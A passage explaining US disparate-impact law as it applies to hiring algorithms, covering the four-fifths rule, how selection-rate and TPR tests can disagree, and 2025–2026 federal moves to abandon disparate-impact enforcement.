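US law has traditionally taken a different approach. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a protected group, even if nobody intended to discriminate. In employment, the usual starting point is the selection rate, the share of all applicants in a group who are selected. The four-fifths rule sets a threshold of 0.8 for the ratio between groups' selection rates. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* stresses that this is a crude test, not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

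Selection rates and TPRs can lead to opposite conclusions. The hiring software with the biased ratings has equal measured TPRs, but it selects 74 of 200 men and 56 of 200 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.76, so the software fails the four-fifths rule, and the warning is justified. But an employer who predicts ability perfectly can also fail the rule if the two groups' base rates differ.

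Qualifications enter the legal analysis later. Knappenberger (2026) summarises the traditional steps in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The worker first shows that a specific policy caused a significant disparity, and the employer then shows that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

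Separate cut-off scores by race conflict with a different prohibition, the one on disparate treatment. However, Hellman argues that a model is sometimes allowed to use race to decide which other features to consider. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants.

The federal government has been abandoning disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy". The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In June 2026, Knappenberger reports, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines were unconstitutional. In the office's view, liability should cover only practices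 that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

Other agencies have taken similar steps:

- The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission has given up such cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.
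- The EEOC has sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

These steps don't repeal the Civil Rights Act of 1991, in which Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law. Workers can still sue under it, and the courts will decide how much of the Justice Department's interpretation to accept.
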